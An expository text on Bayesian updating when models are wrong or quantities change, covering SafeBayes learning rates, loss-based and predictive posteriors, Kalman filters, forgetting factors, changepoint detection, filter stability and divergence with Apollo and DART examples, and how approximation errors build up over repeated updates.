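These results come from data that Grünwald and van Ommen designed to cause trouble for Bayes' rule, and they were testing their own method. The effect is smaller if the easy observations are scattered slightly around zero. One standard prior also worked with 50% easy observations, though it failed when the share was somewhat higher. Some evidence comes from real data, where Rianne de Heide found that SafeBayes clearly outperformed Bayes' rule on daily temperatures at Seattle airport and on air pollution in London. The convergence proof for SafeBayes assumes bounded likelihood ratios,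 which isn't true of normally distributed noise. The proof also applies to an average of all the posteriors so far instead of the latest one.

### What happens to chaining

At a fixed rate, chaining works as before, because a power of a product is the product of the powers. At a rate of 0.5, the batch with 4 heads and 1 tail leads from Beta(1,1) to Beta(3,1.5), and the batch with 3 heads and 2 tails then leads to Beta(4.5,2.5). The reverse order ends in the same place. (A forgetting factor, by contrast, is an exponent on the previous posterior, and makes older data count for less than newer data.)

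But updating at a rate of 0.5 isn't conditioning. If a coin is equally likely to be fair or biased with θ = 3/4, a head should raise the probability that it's biased to 0.6, but at this rate the probability rises only to 0.55. A bookmaker who knows the rate can use the bets from Lewis's argument to guarantee a profit of 0.03 per unit stake. Grünwald and van Ommen, in *Supplementary material of "Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models"*, point out that a person who uses a model they know to be false doesn't really hold the beliefs it expresses. Such a person has no reason to bet at the model's odds, so the argument has little force against them. But they also can't treat the posterior as a statement of what they believe.

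A more practical problem is that changing the rate partway through makes the result depend on the order of the batches. Suppose the learner processes the first batch at a rate of 1, reaching Beta(5,2), and then decides the rate should be 0.5. Adding half of the second batch gives Beta(6.5,3), with a mean of 0.68. With the batches reversed, the result is Beta(6,3.5), with a mean of 0.63. Neither matches the Beta(4.5,2.5) that a rate of 0.5 would give for all the data, because the early tosses still count in full.

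A learner who has kept the original prior and the old rate can repair this without the data. Dividing the old posterior by the original prior leaves the likelihood raised to the old rate, and raising the result to a further power changes the old rate to the new one. Here, that means halving the counts the first batch added, which turns Beta(5,2) into Beta(3,1.5). The last posterior alone isn't enough, because the learner can't tell from it how much came from the prior.

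SafeBayes can also run without storing the data if the learner keeps a separate posterior and running total for every candidate rate. Each posterior comes from an ordinary chain of updates at a fixed rate. The learner uses the totals to choose a rate, but the totals depend on the order of the observations, because they score predictions made from earlier observations. Two learners who see the same data in different orders may therefore choose different rates and end with different posteriors. Grünwald and van Ommen call this a major disadvantage.

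### Losses and slightly wrong data

So far the learning rate is a correction that happens to work. In 2016 Pier Giovanni Bissiri, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker gave a more general reason for updating in this way. Suppose the learner wants the value of θ with the smallest average loss ℓ(θ, x), such as the distance between θ and x, and has no trusted probability model for the data. Their update is

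new posterior ∝ old posterior × e^(−ηℓ(θ, x))

If the loss is log loss, e^(−ηℓ) is the likelihood raised to the power η. Bissiri and colleagues derive the exponential form from premises that include chaining, the requirement that updating on two batches in turn should give the same result as updating once on the batches' total loss.

The loss determines what the learner estimates. With distance as the loss, the posterior concentrates on the median of the data source, and with squared distance it concentrates on the mean. The learner also needs a rate here, because losses have units. Measuring in cents instead of dollars multiplies a distance by 100, so the rate has to be divided by 100 to keep the posterior the same. The argument doesn't determine the rate, and one of the methods that Bissiri and colleagues suggest for setting it did poorly in Grünwald and van Ommen's regression.

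Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson reached a lower rate by a different route, which they call coarsening. They suppose that the model is true of some idealised data and that the recorded data are a slightly distorted version. The learner conditions on the idealised data being close to the recorded data, instead of identical to them. If KL divergence measures closeness and the size of the allowed gap has an exponential distribution, the result is approximately a posterior with the rate

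η = α/(α + n)

where n is the number of observations and a larger α expresses more trust in the model. With α = 100, the first 100 observations count as 50, and 10,000 count as 99. The total never reaches 100, so the posterior stops narrowing. This suits someone who thinks that the model is only roughly right, since past a certain point more data reveal the model's errors and little else. Because the rate falls with each observation, the learner has to keep reducing the weight of the old data, as in the repair above.

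### Posteriors built for prediction

With any fixed positive learning rate, the posterior still normally concentrates on a single hypothesis as data accumulate. In *Post-Bayesian Beliefs*, Knoblauch (2026) argues that this makes little sense for a false model, because no amount of data removes the uncertainty from the model being wrong. Post-Bayesian methods are meant to keep the benefits of Bayesian updating without assuming a true model, a carefully chosen prior or an exactly computable posterior. Learning rates and loss-based updates are examples.

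A more radical example starts from another description of Bayes' rule. Among all distributions Q over the hypotheses, the posterior is the one that minimises

(total log loss of the hypotheses, averaged over Q) + KL(Q, prior)

The first term rewards fit and the second penalises moving away from the prior. *Predictively Oriented Posteriors* (2025) replaces the first term with the log loss of the averaged forecast. The resulting distribution still concentrates on the true hypothesis if the model is true, but otherwise it generally stays spread over several hypotheses and approaches the mixture that forecasts best.

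In the earlier example of a fair coin with θ = 0.4 and θ = 0.6, Bayesian belief swings between the two values forever. After 56 heads in 100 tosses, Bayes' rule gives θ = 0.6 a probability of 0.99 and forecasts heads with probability 0.598. Minimising the new expression gives θ = 0.6 a weight of 0.74, which lowers the forecast to 0.547. As the frequency of heads approaches one half, so does this weight, and the forecast approaches the true probability of 0.5.

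These weights no longer measure how probable each hypothesis is, and the weights from one batch of data can't serve as the prior for the next. Suppose 50 of 100 tosses are heads, with 30 in the first half and 20 in the second. Using all the tosses at once gives both hypotheses a weight of 0.5. Using the weights from the first half as the prior for the second gives the 0.6 hypothesis a weight of 0.29, and reversing the halves gives it 0.71. The results differ because each observation's contribution to the loss depends on the whole mixture, whereas under Bayes' rule it is fixed for each hypothesis, whatever Q is. To update on new data, the learner therefore has to return to the original prior and use all the data.

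Computation has been another obstacle. McLatchie, Sharrock and colleagues (2026), in *Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors*, derive an approximation whose density can be evaluated directly, so many standard sampling methods can be used. *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors* (2026) extends the approach to models in which each hypothesis is a whole function.

SafeBayes lowers the learning rate to stop a mixture of bad hypotheses from looking good, whereas a prediction-oriented posterior is chosen to give the best such mixture. The prediction-oriented posterior is better for a forecaster scored by log loss, and SafeBayes is better for someone who wants to know which four variables affect Y.

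### Enlarging the model instead

A more orthodox Bayesian would reply that the model is at fault. If the data show that the noise varies, the learner should add hypotheses in which it varies, and then apply Bayes' rule, giving the data their full weight. Statisticians such as George Box and Andrew Gelman have long held that checking a model against the data, and revising it when it fails, is part of good Bayesian practice, and Grünwald and van Ommen agree.

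In Grünwald and van Ommen's regression, this advice is good. About half the observations are exactly zero, which anyone who looked at the data would notice. Allowing a separate noise variance for those observations would remove the conflict that drives the posterior towards extra variables. In the polynomial test, Bayes' rule performed very well when they trained it only on the observations for which the model was correct. Lowering the rate in such a case would mean keeping a bad model when a better one is easy to find.

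The advice is harder to follow when nobody knows what the model lacks. Complete protection against hypercompression would require a model that already includes every mixture of its own hypotheses. Grünwald and van Ommen explain that, for this regression, the model would have to let the noise follow any mixture of normal distributions, with arbitrarily many components, which isn't practical. People also use some models they know are false, as in spam filtering and the reconstruction of evolutionary trees, because the models contain hypotheses that are good enough for the task. A lower learning rate can help the learner find those hypotheses.

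A learner who has discarded the data also cannot easily enlarge the model, because weighting a new hypothesis properly requires the old observations. But SafeBayes's running totals take little space to store, and if they favour a learning rate far below 1, the learner at least has a warning that the model or the prior is wrong.

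## Learning about a quantity that changes

A lower learning rate discounts every observation equally, regardless of age, so it helps little when the model is wrong because the quantity is changing. A learner who assumes a fixed level gives old readings as much weight as new ones, even though the old ones measured a level that has since changed.

Suppose a learner takes readings of a level θ, each with a normal error of variance 1, and starts from a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. After n readings, the posterior mean is the sum of the readings divided by n + 1, and the posterior variance is 1/(n + 1). The first reading therefore moves the estimate halfway to the new reading, while the hundredth moves it only 1/101 of the way.

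Now suppose the level is 0 for 100 readings and then jumps to 1 for the next 100. If the errors average out, the posterior mean ends at 100/201, or about 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.07, so the current level is seven standard deviations away. The learner would need 909 readings at the new level to raise the estimate to 0.9, and more if the level had stayed at 0 for longer.

The same thing happens in regression. *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (2020) proves that the variance of the estimated coefficients goes to zero under persistent excitation, which means that the inputs keep varying enough to provide information about every coefficient. This is desirable if the coefficients are fixed, but if they change, the estimates stop tracking them.

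### A prediction between updates

The remedy is to add a step. Before using the last posterior as the next prior, the learner passes it through a model of how the quantity changes:

p(θₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ p(θₙ₊₁ | θₙ) p(θₙ | x₁, …, xₙ) dθₙ

The result is a prediction of the next level, which serves as the prior for the next reading. Lauritzen describes the cycle as predict, observe, filter, where filtering means finding the posterior for the current state. The cycle relies on two assumptions, listed in lecture notes from Binghamton University. The next state must depend on the past only through the current state, and each reading must depend only on the state at that moment, apart from independent noise. Under these assumptions, prior sufficiency still holds, so the learner can discard the old readings.

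For example, suppose a coin is either fair or biased with θ = 3/4, and between tosses there is a 1% chance that someone swaps it for the other kind. If P is the probability after one toss that the coin is biased, the probability before the next toss is 0.99P + 0.01(1 − P), which lies between 0.01 and 0.99. However many tosses have favoured the biased coin, six tails in a row are therefore enough to make the fair coin more probable. A probability of zero is no longer permanent either, since the prediction raises it to 0.01.

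When the state can change, estimating its past value is a separate problem from estimating its present one. Statisticians call using later readings to revise an estimate of an earlier state smoothing. To do this, a learner has to keep the earlier posteriors as well as the latest one.

### The Kalman filter

If the level takes a normally distributed step between readings, the whole cycle needs only two numbers. Suppose the posterior has mean m and variance P, the steps have mean 0 and variance q, and the reading errors have variance r. Independent variances add, so the prediction has mean m and variance P + q. The reading x is a second estimate of the same level, with variance r. Multiplying the two normal curves weights each estimate by its precision, which gives

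K = (P + q) / (P + q + r)

new mean = m + K(x − m)

new variance = K r

The Kalman gain, K, is the weight on the new reading. Engineers name the method after Rudolf Kalman, who published it in 1960, but Lauritzen reports that the Danish statistician T. N. Thiele had worked it out in full in 1880.

With q = 0, this is the fixed-level learner again, and K falls towards zero. With q = 0.1, r = 1 and the same original prior, K starts at 0.50, falls to 0.38 and 0.32, and settles at 0.27, where the posterior variance is also 0.27. Each prediction then raises the variance to 0.37, and each reading brings it back to 0.27. After a jump in the level, the gap between the estimate and the new level shrinks by 27% with every reading, so ten readings close 96% of it.

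The gains depend on q, r and the original variance, but not on the readings, so an engineer can calculate them all in advance. For the same reason, the filter's calculated uncertainty is the same however inaccurate its predictions are.

### Forgetting factors

A learner without a model of change can discount old data by raising the previous posterior to a power λ, a forgetting factor slightly below one. For a normal distribution, this leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies the precision by λ. *Generalized Forgetting Recursive Least Squares* (2023) gives the resulting update for regression, which multiplies the old precision by λ and then adds the information from the new observation. An observation that is k steps old has weight λᵏ, and the original prior is discounted in the same way.

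With λ = 0.98, the weights 1 + 0.98 + 0.98² + … add up to 50, so the learner has an effective memory of about 50 observations. The weight on a new reading settles at 1/50. In the jump example, the estimate reaches 0.88 after 100 readings at the new level, with a standard deviation of 0.14.

For a single level with regular readings, forgetting is eventually the same as a Kalman filter with a particular change variance, here about 0.0004. The two methods differ when information stops arriving. Suppose a shop estimates how its sales respond to price and to advertising, and then doesn't advertise for 500 days. A random-walk model with that change variance adds 0.2 to the variance of the advertising effect. A forgetting factor of 0.98 multiplies it by about 24,000, so the first noisy day of advertising will replace nearly everything the shop had learned about that effect. Engineers call this covariance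 windup. *SIFt-RLS* (2024) warns that some of the variances may grow without bound, and proposes forgetting only in directions where new data bring information.

### Changepoint detection

Some quantities stay constant for a long time and then jump. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, treat the time since the last jump, called the run length, as another unknown. They assume that the values before and after a jump are independent, so only readings from the current run help estimate the current level.

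The learner keeps one posterior for each possible run length r, calculated from the original prior and the last r readings. Let wᵣ be the joint probability of run length r and all the data so far, and let h be the hazard, the probability of a jump at each step. When a new reading arrives:

1. For each r, find πᵣ, the probability density that the posterior for that run length gave to the reading.
2. If the run continues, its length grows by one: new wᵣ₊₁ = wᵣ πᵣ (1 − h).
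3. If it ends, the length returns to zero: new w₀ = Σ wᵣ πᵣ h, summed over all r.
4. Divide every w by their total to get the probabilities of the run lengths.
5. Update each continuing run's posterior with the reading, and give run length zero the original prior.

To forecast the next reading, the learner averages the forecasts for all the run lengths, weighting each by the probability of that run length. The hazard can depend on the length of the run. A constant hazard of 1/250 means that runs last 250 readings on average.

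Suppose 100 readings average 0 and the next ten average 1. With this hazard, the odds are 13 to 1 against a jump at reading 100, compared with no jump at all. If the next 25 average 1 instead, the odds are 12 to 1 in favour. The Kalman filter above would have moved its estimate nearly all the way from 0 to 1 in ten readings. But once the changepoint learner accepts the jump, it drops the old readings, and its estimate becomes steadily more precise until the next jump.

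Adams and MacKay ran the method on 4,050 magnetic measurements taken while drilling a well, where the average shifts abruptly between layers of rock. The most probable run length dropped to zero at the visible shifts, and the forecasts became less certain just afterwards, as they should. They gave similar demonstrations with stock returns and coal-mining disasters. All three show that the method works on real data, but none includes a comparison with other methods.

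The number of run lengths grows with every reading, and so does the work per step. Dropping the least probable ones, up to a total probability of about 1 in 10,000, keeps the average work per step roughly proportional to the typical run length. A more basic limitation is that the method returns to the original prior after each jump, which *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) calls a prior reset. This makes sense for layers of rock, but when a quantity moves in small steps, it discards the old level, which is a good guide to the new one.

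### The price of watching for change

All these methods lose accuracy if the level never moves. The Kalman filter with q = 0.1 keeps giving 27% of the weight to the latest reading, so its estimate is never better than an average of about six readings. With a forgetting factor of 0.98, the estimate eventually becomes about as good as an average of 99 readings, then stops improving. The fixed-level learner is more accurate than that after 100 readings and keeps improving.

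The log-loss guarantee for false models limits how much log loss changepoint detection can add. The hypotheses include "no jump so far", which has prior probability (249/250)ⁿ after n readings. The changepoint learner's total log loss therefore exceeds the fixed-level learner's by at most about 0.004 per reading, or 0.8 over 200 readings.

| Learner | Estimate 100 readings after the jump from 0 to 1 | Posterior standard deviation | Long-run extra log loss per forecast if the level never changes |
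|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Kalman filter, q = 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.079 |
| Forgetting factor 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.005 |
| Changepoints, hazard 1/250 | just under 1 | about 0.1 | at most 0.004 |

The example favours the changepoint learner, whose assumptions fit a single jump. If the level drifted slowly, that learner would have to approximate the drift with a series of jumps. The settings matter as much as the method. A Kalman filter with q = 0.0004 would give nearly the same results as the forgetting factor. A learner who doesn't know q can run several filters with different values and weight them by their marginal likelihoods, since each value of q is another hypothesis.

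### When the original prior stops mattering

Suppose two learners use the same Kalman filter on the same readings but start with different means. The prediction step leaves the gap between their means unchanged, and each reading multiplies it by 1 − K. With K = 0.27, a gap of 10 falls below a trillionth within 100 readings. A filter is stable if learners with different original priors come to agree in this way.

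Two learners who assume a fixed level also come to agree, but far more slowly. *Discrete time nonlinear filters with informative observations are stable* (Van Handel, 2008) uses this case to show that agreement need not be exponentially fast. With the unit variances used here, the gap after n readings is the original gap divided by n + 1, so a gap of 10 is still about 0.1 after 100 readings. Learners who expect change agree faster because they discount their old data and their original priors.

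Van Handel describes two mechanisms that can make a filter stable. First, the state may depend less and less on where it started. If the level halves at each step before random noise is added, two learners' predictions move closer together even without readings. Second, the readings may be informative enough to override the prior. Suppose the level doubles at every step, with no random change, and each reading has an error of variance 1. The gain settles at 0.75. Each step then doubles the gap between the learners and each reading cuts it to a quarter, so the gap halves overall.

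Van Handel's theorem covers the second mechanism in general. It applies when each reading is a function of the state plus independent noise, and the state could be recovered from the reading if there were no noise. Under mild conditions that normal noise satisfies, the learners' beliefs then converge to each other however the state changes. The theorem also requires the second learner to give positive probability to every event in the data that has positive probability under the first learner's prior, which is assumed to be correct. The proof starts from Blackwell and Dubins's result that the learners' forecasts of the next reading converge, then removes the effect of the noise to show that their beliefs about the state also converge. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

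*Duality Theory for Filter Stability in Hidden Markov Models* (Mehta, 2026) describes an example, due to Thomas Kaijser, in which the first mechanism fails. A counter moves around four positions in a circle, numbered 1 to 4. At each step it stays put or moves on by one, with equal probability. Observers see only a signal of whether its position is odd or even. After many steps, the counter is equally likely to be anywhere, wherever it began. But the signal changes exactly when the counter moves, so observers can count every move. Suppose the first signal is odd, and one observer gives position 1 a probability of 0.9 as the starting point while another gives it 0.1. The total variation distance between their beliefs stays at 0.8 forever.

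Adding a small chance of error to every signal makes this filter stable, meaning that the learners come to agree. They lose count of the moves, and their opinions about the starting position gradually stop mattering. But they don't find the counter, because positions 1 and 3 produce the same signals, as do 2 and 4. Both learners end up equally unsure which of two opposite positions the counter is in.

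Mehta proves that, with finitely many states and signals, any one of three conditions makes the filter stable for learners who agree on which starting states are possible:

- The state forgets where it started, and every signal is possible in every state.
- The system is observable, which means that different priors always imply different probabilities for the signals.
- The system is detectable, which means that any difference between priors that the signals can't reveal dies out by itself, and every signal is possible in every state.

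The last condition combines the two mechanisms. Two people who disagree about whether a coin is a nickel or a dime will go on disagreeing if they hear only the results of its tosses. If someone else occasionally swaps one kind of coin for the other at random, the disagreement fades, even though neither person sees the coin.

*Stochastic Observability and Filter Stability under Several Criteria* (2018) cites observability and controllability as the classical conditions for the Kalman filter. Roughly, controllability requires the random changes to reach every part of the state. A fixed level has no random changes, which is why agreement about it comes slowly.

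### Filter divergence

These results assume that the learners share a correct model of how the level changes. If both underestimate how much it moves, they may agree closely and both be wrong.

Suppose the level rises by 0.1 at every reading. The Kalman filter with q = 0.1 models random steps with no trend, yet its estimate stays only 0.27 behind the level, about half the posterior standard deviation. With q = 0.0001, the estimate ends up about 10 behind, while the posterior standard deviation is 0.1. With q = 0, the lag grows without limit. After 100 readings the level is 10 and the estimate is 5, and the posterior standard deviation is again 0.1.

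Engineers call this filter divergence. *Data Assimilation in the Geosciences* (2017) describes it as a dramatic, unrecoverable departure from the true signal, often after the filter has repeatedly underestimated its error. Each update reduces the stated variance, and the assumed dynamics don't add enough back. Once the variance of the prediction is far below that of the readings, new readings hardly change the estimate. The causes include ignoring errors in the model of change and ignoring correlations between measurement errors. The second is the same mistake as treating repeated weighings on one badly calibrated scale as independent.

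Apollo's navigation computers had this problem. They combined predicted positions and velocities with sightings and radar measurements, and stored their uncertainty in a matrix called the error transition matrix. In *Apollo Experience Report*, Savely, Cockrell and Pines (1972) call the "saturation" of this matrix the major problem in this part of the navigation system. Corrections were reasonable at first, but quickly shrank until they were too small to be useful. Mission planners worked around this by resetting the matrix repeatedly, but deciding when to reset it took extensive analysis before each flight. Savely and colleagues note that an unplanned course could have made the schedule less effective. For updates during navigation, they recommend adding an extra source of error to the matrix to account for what the model of motion leaves out, as q does in the Kalman filter.

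Simulations for Apollo 10 showed that estimating a constant error quickly can also do harm. The lunar module's computer estimated constant errors in its radar angles along with the positions of the spacecraft. Rolling the module by 180 degrees between the first two sets of measurements immediately gave good estimates of these errors but made the navigation less accurate. Savely and colleagues explain that the filter could not distinguish an error in the assumed position of the other spacecraft from an error in the radar angles. When the filter estimated the angle errors gradually, those estimates absorbed the position error. After the roll, its uncertainty about the angle errors was too small for it to adjust them, so the position error affected the estimated position instead.

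NASA's current advice follows the same reasoning. Carpenter and D'Souza (2025), in *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, warn against treating a sensor's bias as a constant, because the variance of the estimate then goes to zero as measurements accumulate, and the estimate can become stale. Modeling the bias as a random walk keeps the variance positive but lets it grow without limit during a long gap in the data. They recommend a model in which the bias changes at random but tends to return to zero, so that the variance levels off. Under this model, however, a good estimate of a lasting bias decays toward zero during a long gap.

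### Too little weight on new measurements

In 2005 the spacecraft DART collided with a satellite it was meant to approach without human help. Its software combined predicted and measured positions, weighting them by a gain that engineers had changed late in development without proper testing. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, the new gain made the software rely too heavily on its estimates. When estimate and measurement moved too far apart, the software discarded the estimate and started again from the readings of a satellite-navigation receiver, whose velocity measurements were off by about 0.6 metres per second. The estimate and measurement then drifted apart again, and this repeated about every three minutes. Just before the collision, DART was approaching the satellite at 1.5 metres per second, but its software calculated that the satellite was 130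 metres away and that DART was backing away from it.

Investigators found that the original, higher gain would have broken the cycle. But the faulty velocity readings and a design that was too sensitive to them also contributed to the failure. NASA's account doesn't mention a Kalman filter or link the gain to an assumption about how much the state changes. The case shows what can happen when measurements get too little weight, but it isn't a clear example of a filter becoming overconfident as data accumulated. It also shows that resetting a filter doesn't help for long if the gain and the data used for the restart are still wrong.

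A learner can often detect divergence by comparing its squared forecast errors with the variance its model predicts for them. In the original jump example, the fixed-level model predicts that squared errors will average about 1.0. Over the 100 readings after the jump they average about 1.5, which is more than three standard deviations above the predicted average. The posterior standard deviation does not reveal the divergence, because it shrinks at the same rate whatever the readings are.

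A single large error is harder to interpret, because the level may have jumped or the reading may be faulty. Robust filters assume that readings occasionally have very large errors, so they give surprising readings less weight. This protects the estimate from a broken sensor but delays the response to a real jump. Further readings usually show which explanation is right, if the filter still gives them enough weight to change the estimate. Robust filters can also diverge. *A Normal Variance Mixture Model for Robust Kalman Filtering* (2025) counts a robust filter as having diverged if, after it settles, its squared error ever exceeds the largest that an ordinary Kalman filter reached in any trial under the same conditions.

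## How approximation errors pass from one update to the next

The Kalman filter can pass on its whole posterior as two numbers because, under its assumptions, the posterior is exactly normal. For coin tosses, a Beta posterior can also be passed on exactly as two numbers. Most models have no such exact summary, so the learner has to pass on an approximation, and the next update starts from a slightly wrong prior.

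The error after an update has two sources. The step error is the distance between the new approximation and the exact result of updating the same, possibly wrong, prior. The inherited error is the distance between that exact result and the correct posterior, which the learner would have reached without approximating at any step. In total variation distance, the total error is at most the sum of the two. More accurate computation reduces the step error, but the inherited error depends on how the new data change the error already in the prior.

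### How much an update can magnify an old error

Wang and Gorodetsky (2025), in *A Global Lipschitz Stability Perspective for Understanding Approximate Approaches*, prove that one exact update multiplies the total variation distance between two priors by at most

maximum likelihood / marginal likelihood

The maximum is over all hypotheses. The marginal likelihood can come from either prior, so the larger one gives the better bound.

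Let p and p′ be the two priors, and suppose that p gives the data the larger marginal likelihood, Z. The distance d between the priors is the total amount by which p exceeds p′ on the hypotheses where p is larger. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by a likelihood no greater than the maximum, L, then divides by the marginal likelihood, which is Z for p and no larger than Z for p′. The distance between the posteriors is therefore at most Ld/Z.

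Suppose one learner assigns probability 0.5 to a coin being biased (θ = 3/4) rather than fair, and another assigns 0.6. After a tail, the larger likelihood is 0.5 and the larger marginal likelihood is 0.375, so the distance between their probabilities can grow from 0.1 to at most 0.1 × 0.5/0.375 ≈ 0.133. The actual posteriors are 0.333 and 0.429, about 0.095 apart.

Adding the step error gives a recursion:

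error after step k ≤ (Lₖ/Zₖ) × error after step k − 1 + step error at k

The bound multiplies each step's error by the ratios from all later steps. Zₖ can be the marginal likelihood under the approximate prior, so a learner who can estimate the step errors can calculate the bound without knowing the correct posterior. Because Zₖ is an average of the likelihood, it can't exceed the likelihood's maximum, so the ratio is never below 1 and the bound never falls. Wang and Gorodetsky stress that the total error stays bounded if the step errors do. This adds little by itself for total variation distance, which can never exceed 1.

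The ratio is large when the data are surprising, meaning that the learner gave them a low probability but they are highly probable under some hypothesis. The actual error can then grow, as well as the bound on it. Suppose the correct prior probability of H is 0.001, but an approximation has doubled it to 0.002. The learner then observes data that are certain if H is true and have a probability of 0.001 otherwise. The correct posterior is 0.50 and the approximate one is 0.67, so the error has grown from 0.001 to 0.17, compared with a bound of 0.33.

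With ordinary data, the bound becomes far too loose over many updates. If a learner already knows a level almost exactly and takes readings with normal errors, a reading z standard deviations from the level multiplies the bound by about e^(z²/2), which is 7 for z = 2 and 90 for z = 3. The average of z² is 1, so ten readings typically multiply the bound by about e⁵, or 148, while the actual distance between two learners who differ only in their prior means shrinks.

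Part of the slack comes from taking a separate maximum for each observation. In the example of ten tosses with seven heads, each head has its maximum likelihood of 1 at θ = 1, and each tail has its maximum of 1 at θ = 0. Starting from Beta(1,1), the ten ratios multiply to 1,320. If the learner treats the tosses as one batch, the maximum is over a single θ shared by all ten, and the ratio is only 2.9.

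Wang and Gorodetsky tested the one-update bound on pairs of normal priors, including a pair with means of −10 and 8. Over 20 updates the bound became tighter, and it was sometimes very close to the actual distance. However, they recalculated the bound at each update from the actual distance just before that update, so the slack never accumulated. They also used the same reading every time, so the posteriors moved towards the values that made that reading most probable, where the ratio approaches 1.

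Old errors often shrink as data arrive, though the bound doesn't reflect this. Wang and Gorodetsky give separate conditions under which an update reduces the distance between the correct and approximate distributions. Roughly, both priors must give most of their probability to the hypotheses that fit the new data well, and they must differ mainly on hypotheses that fit badly. Suppose both priors give hypothesis A a probability of 0.8, but one gives B 0.15 and C 0.05 while the other gives B 0.05 and C 0.15. Data with probability 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B and C reduce the distance from 0.1 to 0.014. The total error then falls as long as the new step error is smaller than this reduction. A learner can't check the conditions directly, because they involve the correct prior.

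For a changing state, Wang and Gorodetsky suggest that a cruder approximation may be better if it makes later steps more accurate, since the effect of the earlier error eventually fades. This advice depends on a condition they elsewhere call quite restrictive. For each reading, the probability of the state's move times the probability of the reading must stay between two positive constants. Models in which both distributions are normal violate this condition.

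### Errors in the mean

With a normal prior, one can say more exactly what happens to a small error in the mean. Hansen and Tong (2026), in *Tweedie's Formula and Score-Driven Updating*, show that an exact update multiplies it by

posterior variance / prior variance

If the prior has mean a and variance P, moving the mean by a small amount δ multiplies the prior density at θ by about 1 + δ(θ − a)/P. The posterior density changes by the same factor, up to normalisation, which moves its mean by δ/P times the posterior variance.

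The ratio is at most 1 if the log-likelihood is concave, meaning its graph never curves upwards. This holds when reading errors are normally distributed. The ratio is then 1 − K, the factor by which each reading shrinks the gap between two learners who use the same Kalman filter, so a single error in the mean fades as more readings arrive.

*Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (Stevenson, Bürkner and colleagues, 2026) derives the same ratio for a sampler that updates one block of parameters at a time, and points out that a ratio above 1 magnifies the error. The ratio can exceed 1 when the likelihood has several peaks. Suppose θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and an accurate sensor shows that θ is 2 away from zero but not in which direction. The posterior is split between 2 and −2, so its variance is 4, four times the prior variance. An error of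 0.1 in the prior mean then becomes an error of 0.39 in the posterior mean.

Errors in the same direction can also build up faster than updates shrink them. If every update multiplies old errors by at most c < 1, Hansen and Tong's bound on the accumulated error is the bound on a single step's error divided by 1 − c. Suppose each approximation puts the mean 0.01 too high. In the Kalman filter with q = 0.1, c settles at 0.73 and the total error levels off at 0.01/0.27, or 0.037. For the learner who assumes a fixed level, c approaches 1, and the error after 100 readings is 0.51, about five times the posterior standard deviation.

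The error from each update often shrinks as the learner becomes more certain. Hansen and Tong study a simple approximation that moves the mean by the prior variance times the slope of the log-likelihood at the old mean. In simulated single updates with Poisson counts, doubling the prior variance from 0.16 to 0.32 roughly quadrupled the typical error, from 0.20 to 0.79. Using the slope at the new mean instead, which requires solving an equation, reduced the error at the larger variance to 0.037.

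A small average error per step does not guarantee an accurate final result. The sampler that Stevenson and colleagues study makes repeated passes over the same data, using neural networks to approximate some of the updates. They construct an example in which the average error per pass, measured under the correct posterior, is arbitrarily small, yet the sampler ends up putting almost all the probability in the wrong place. In one version, it gives 98% probability to a state whose true probability is 2%. The approximation is bad only in that state, but the sampler rarely leaves once it gets there. Testing an approximation only in typical cases can miss this kind of failure.

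### Errors in the spread

Suppose each step gets the mean right for its prior but reports half the correct variance. The readings have an error variance of 1, and the original prior has a precision of 1. An exact update adds 1 to the precision, and halving the variance then doubles the result:

new precision = 2 × (old precision + 1)

| Readings so far | Correct precision | Precision with halving | Correct weight on the next reading | Weight with halving |
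|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 1/4 | 1/11 |
| 5 | 6 | 94 | 1/7 | 1/95 |
| 10 | 11 | 3,070 | 1/12 | 1/3,071 |

This learner in effect uses a forgetting factor of 2, so the weight of old evidence doubles at every step instead of fading. In the long run, the original prior mean has a third of the total weight, the first reading has another third, and each later reading has half the weight of the one before it. If the prior mean is 0 and every reading is 3, the estimate approaches 2. After ten readings the reported standard deviation is 0.018, so a level of 3 is about 55 standard deviations from the estimate.

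Each step in this example halves the variance, which introduces an error of 0.17 in total variation distance. Because this error recurs at every step, the distance from the correct posterior reaches 0.99 after ten readings. If only the first step halves the variance and the others are exact, the precision after ten readings is 13 instead of 11, and the relative difference keeps shrinking with further readings.

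Overstating the variance is less dangerous. A learner who doubled it at every step would stay at a precision of 1. They would never learn the level accurately, but they would keep giving each new reading half the weight, so they could still correct a bad estimate.

### Variational approximation

A common way to chain updates is to replace each posterior with the closest member of a convenient family, such as the normal distributions. Engineers call this assumed density filtering. *Streaming Variational Bayes* (2013) applies it to large datasets, using the approximate posterior from each batch as the prior for the next. *A trust-region method for stochastic variational inference with applications to streaming data* (2015) describes each step as minimising KL(q, p), where q is the new approximation and p is the exact result of updating the previous approximation.

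Minimising KL(q, p) is convenient because the average is over q, which the learner can handle, and the unknown marginal likelihood only adds a constant. But it tends to understate the spread of p. The divergence increases greatly when q puts probability where p is almost zero, but only slightly when q leaves out a region where p is substantial, because q gives that region little weight in the average. Minimising KL(p, q) has the opposite tendency, and for normal approximations it reproduces the mean and variance of p.

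For example, suppose two objects have unknown weights, each with an independent normal prior with mean 5 and variance 1. A scale reads 10 for the two together, with an error variance of 0.01, so the learner now knows the sum well but each weight only roughly. The scale then reads 4 for the first object alone, with the same error variance, so the second should weigh about 6. A learner who kept only a separate normal distribution for each weight after the first reading would have lost the correlation between them, and would still estimate the second weight at 5.

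| Method | Second weight after the combined reading | After both readings |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 5 ± 0.71 | 5.97 ± 0.14 |
| Independent normals, minimising KL(q, p) | 5 ± 0.10 | 5 ± 0.10 |
| Independent normals, minimising KL(p, q) | 5 ± 0.71 | 5 ± 0.71 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations. Neither approximation reflects the new information, but only the usual variational one has a standard deviation small enough to rule out the right answer.

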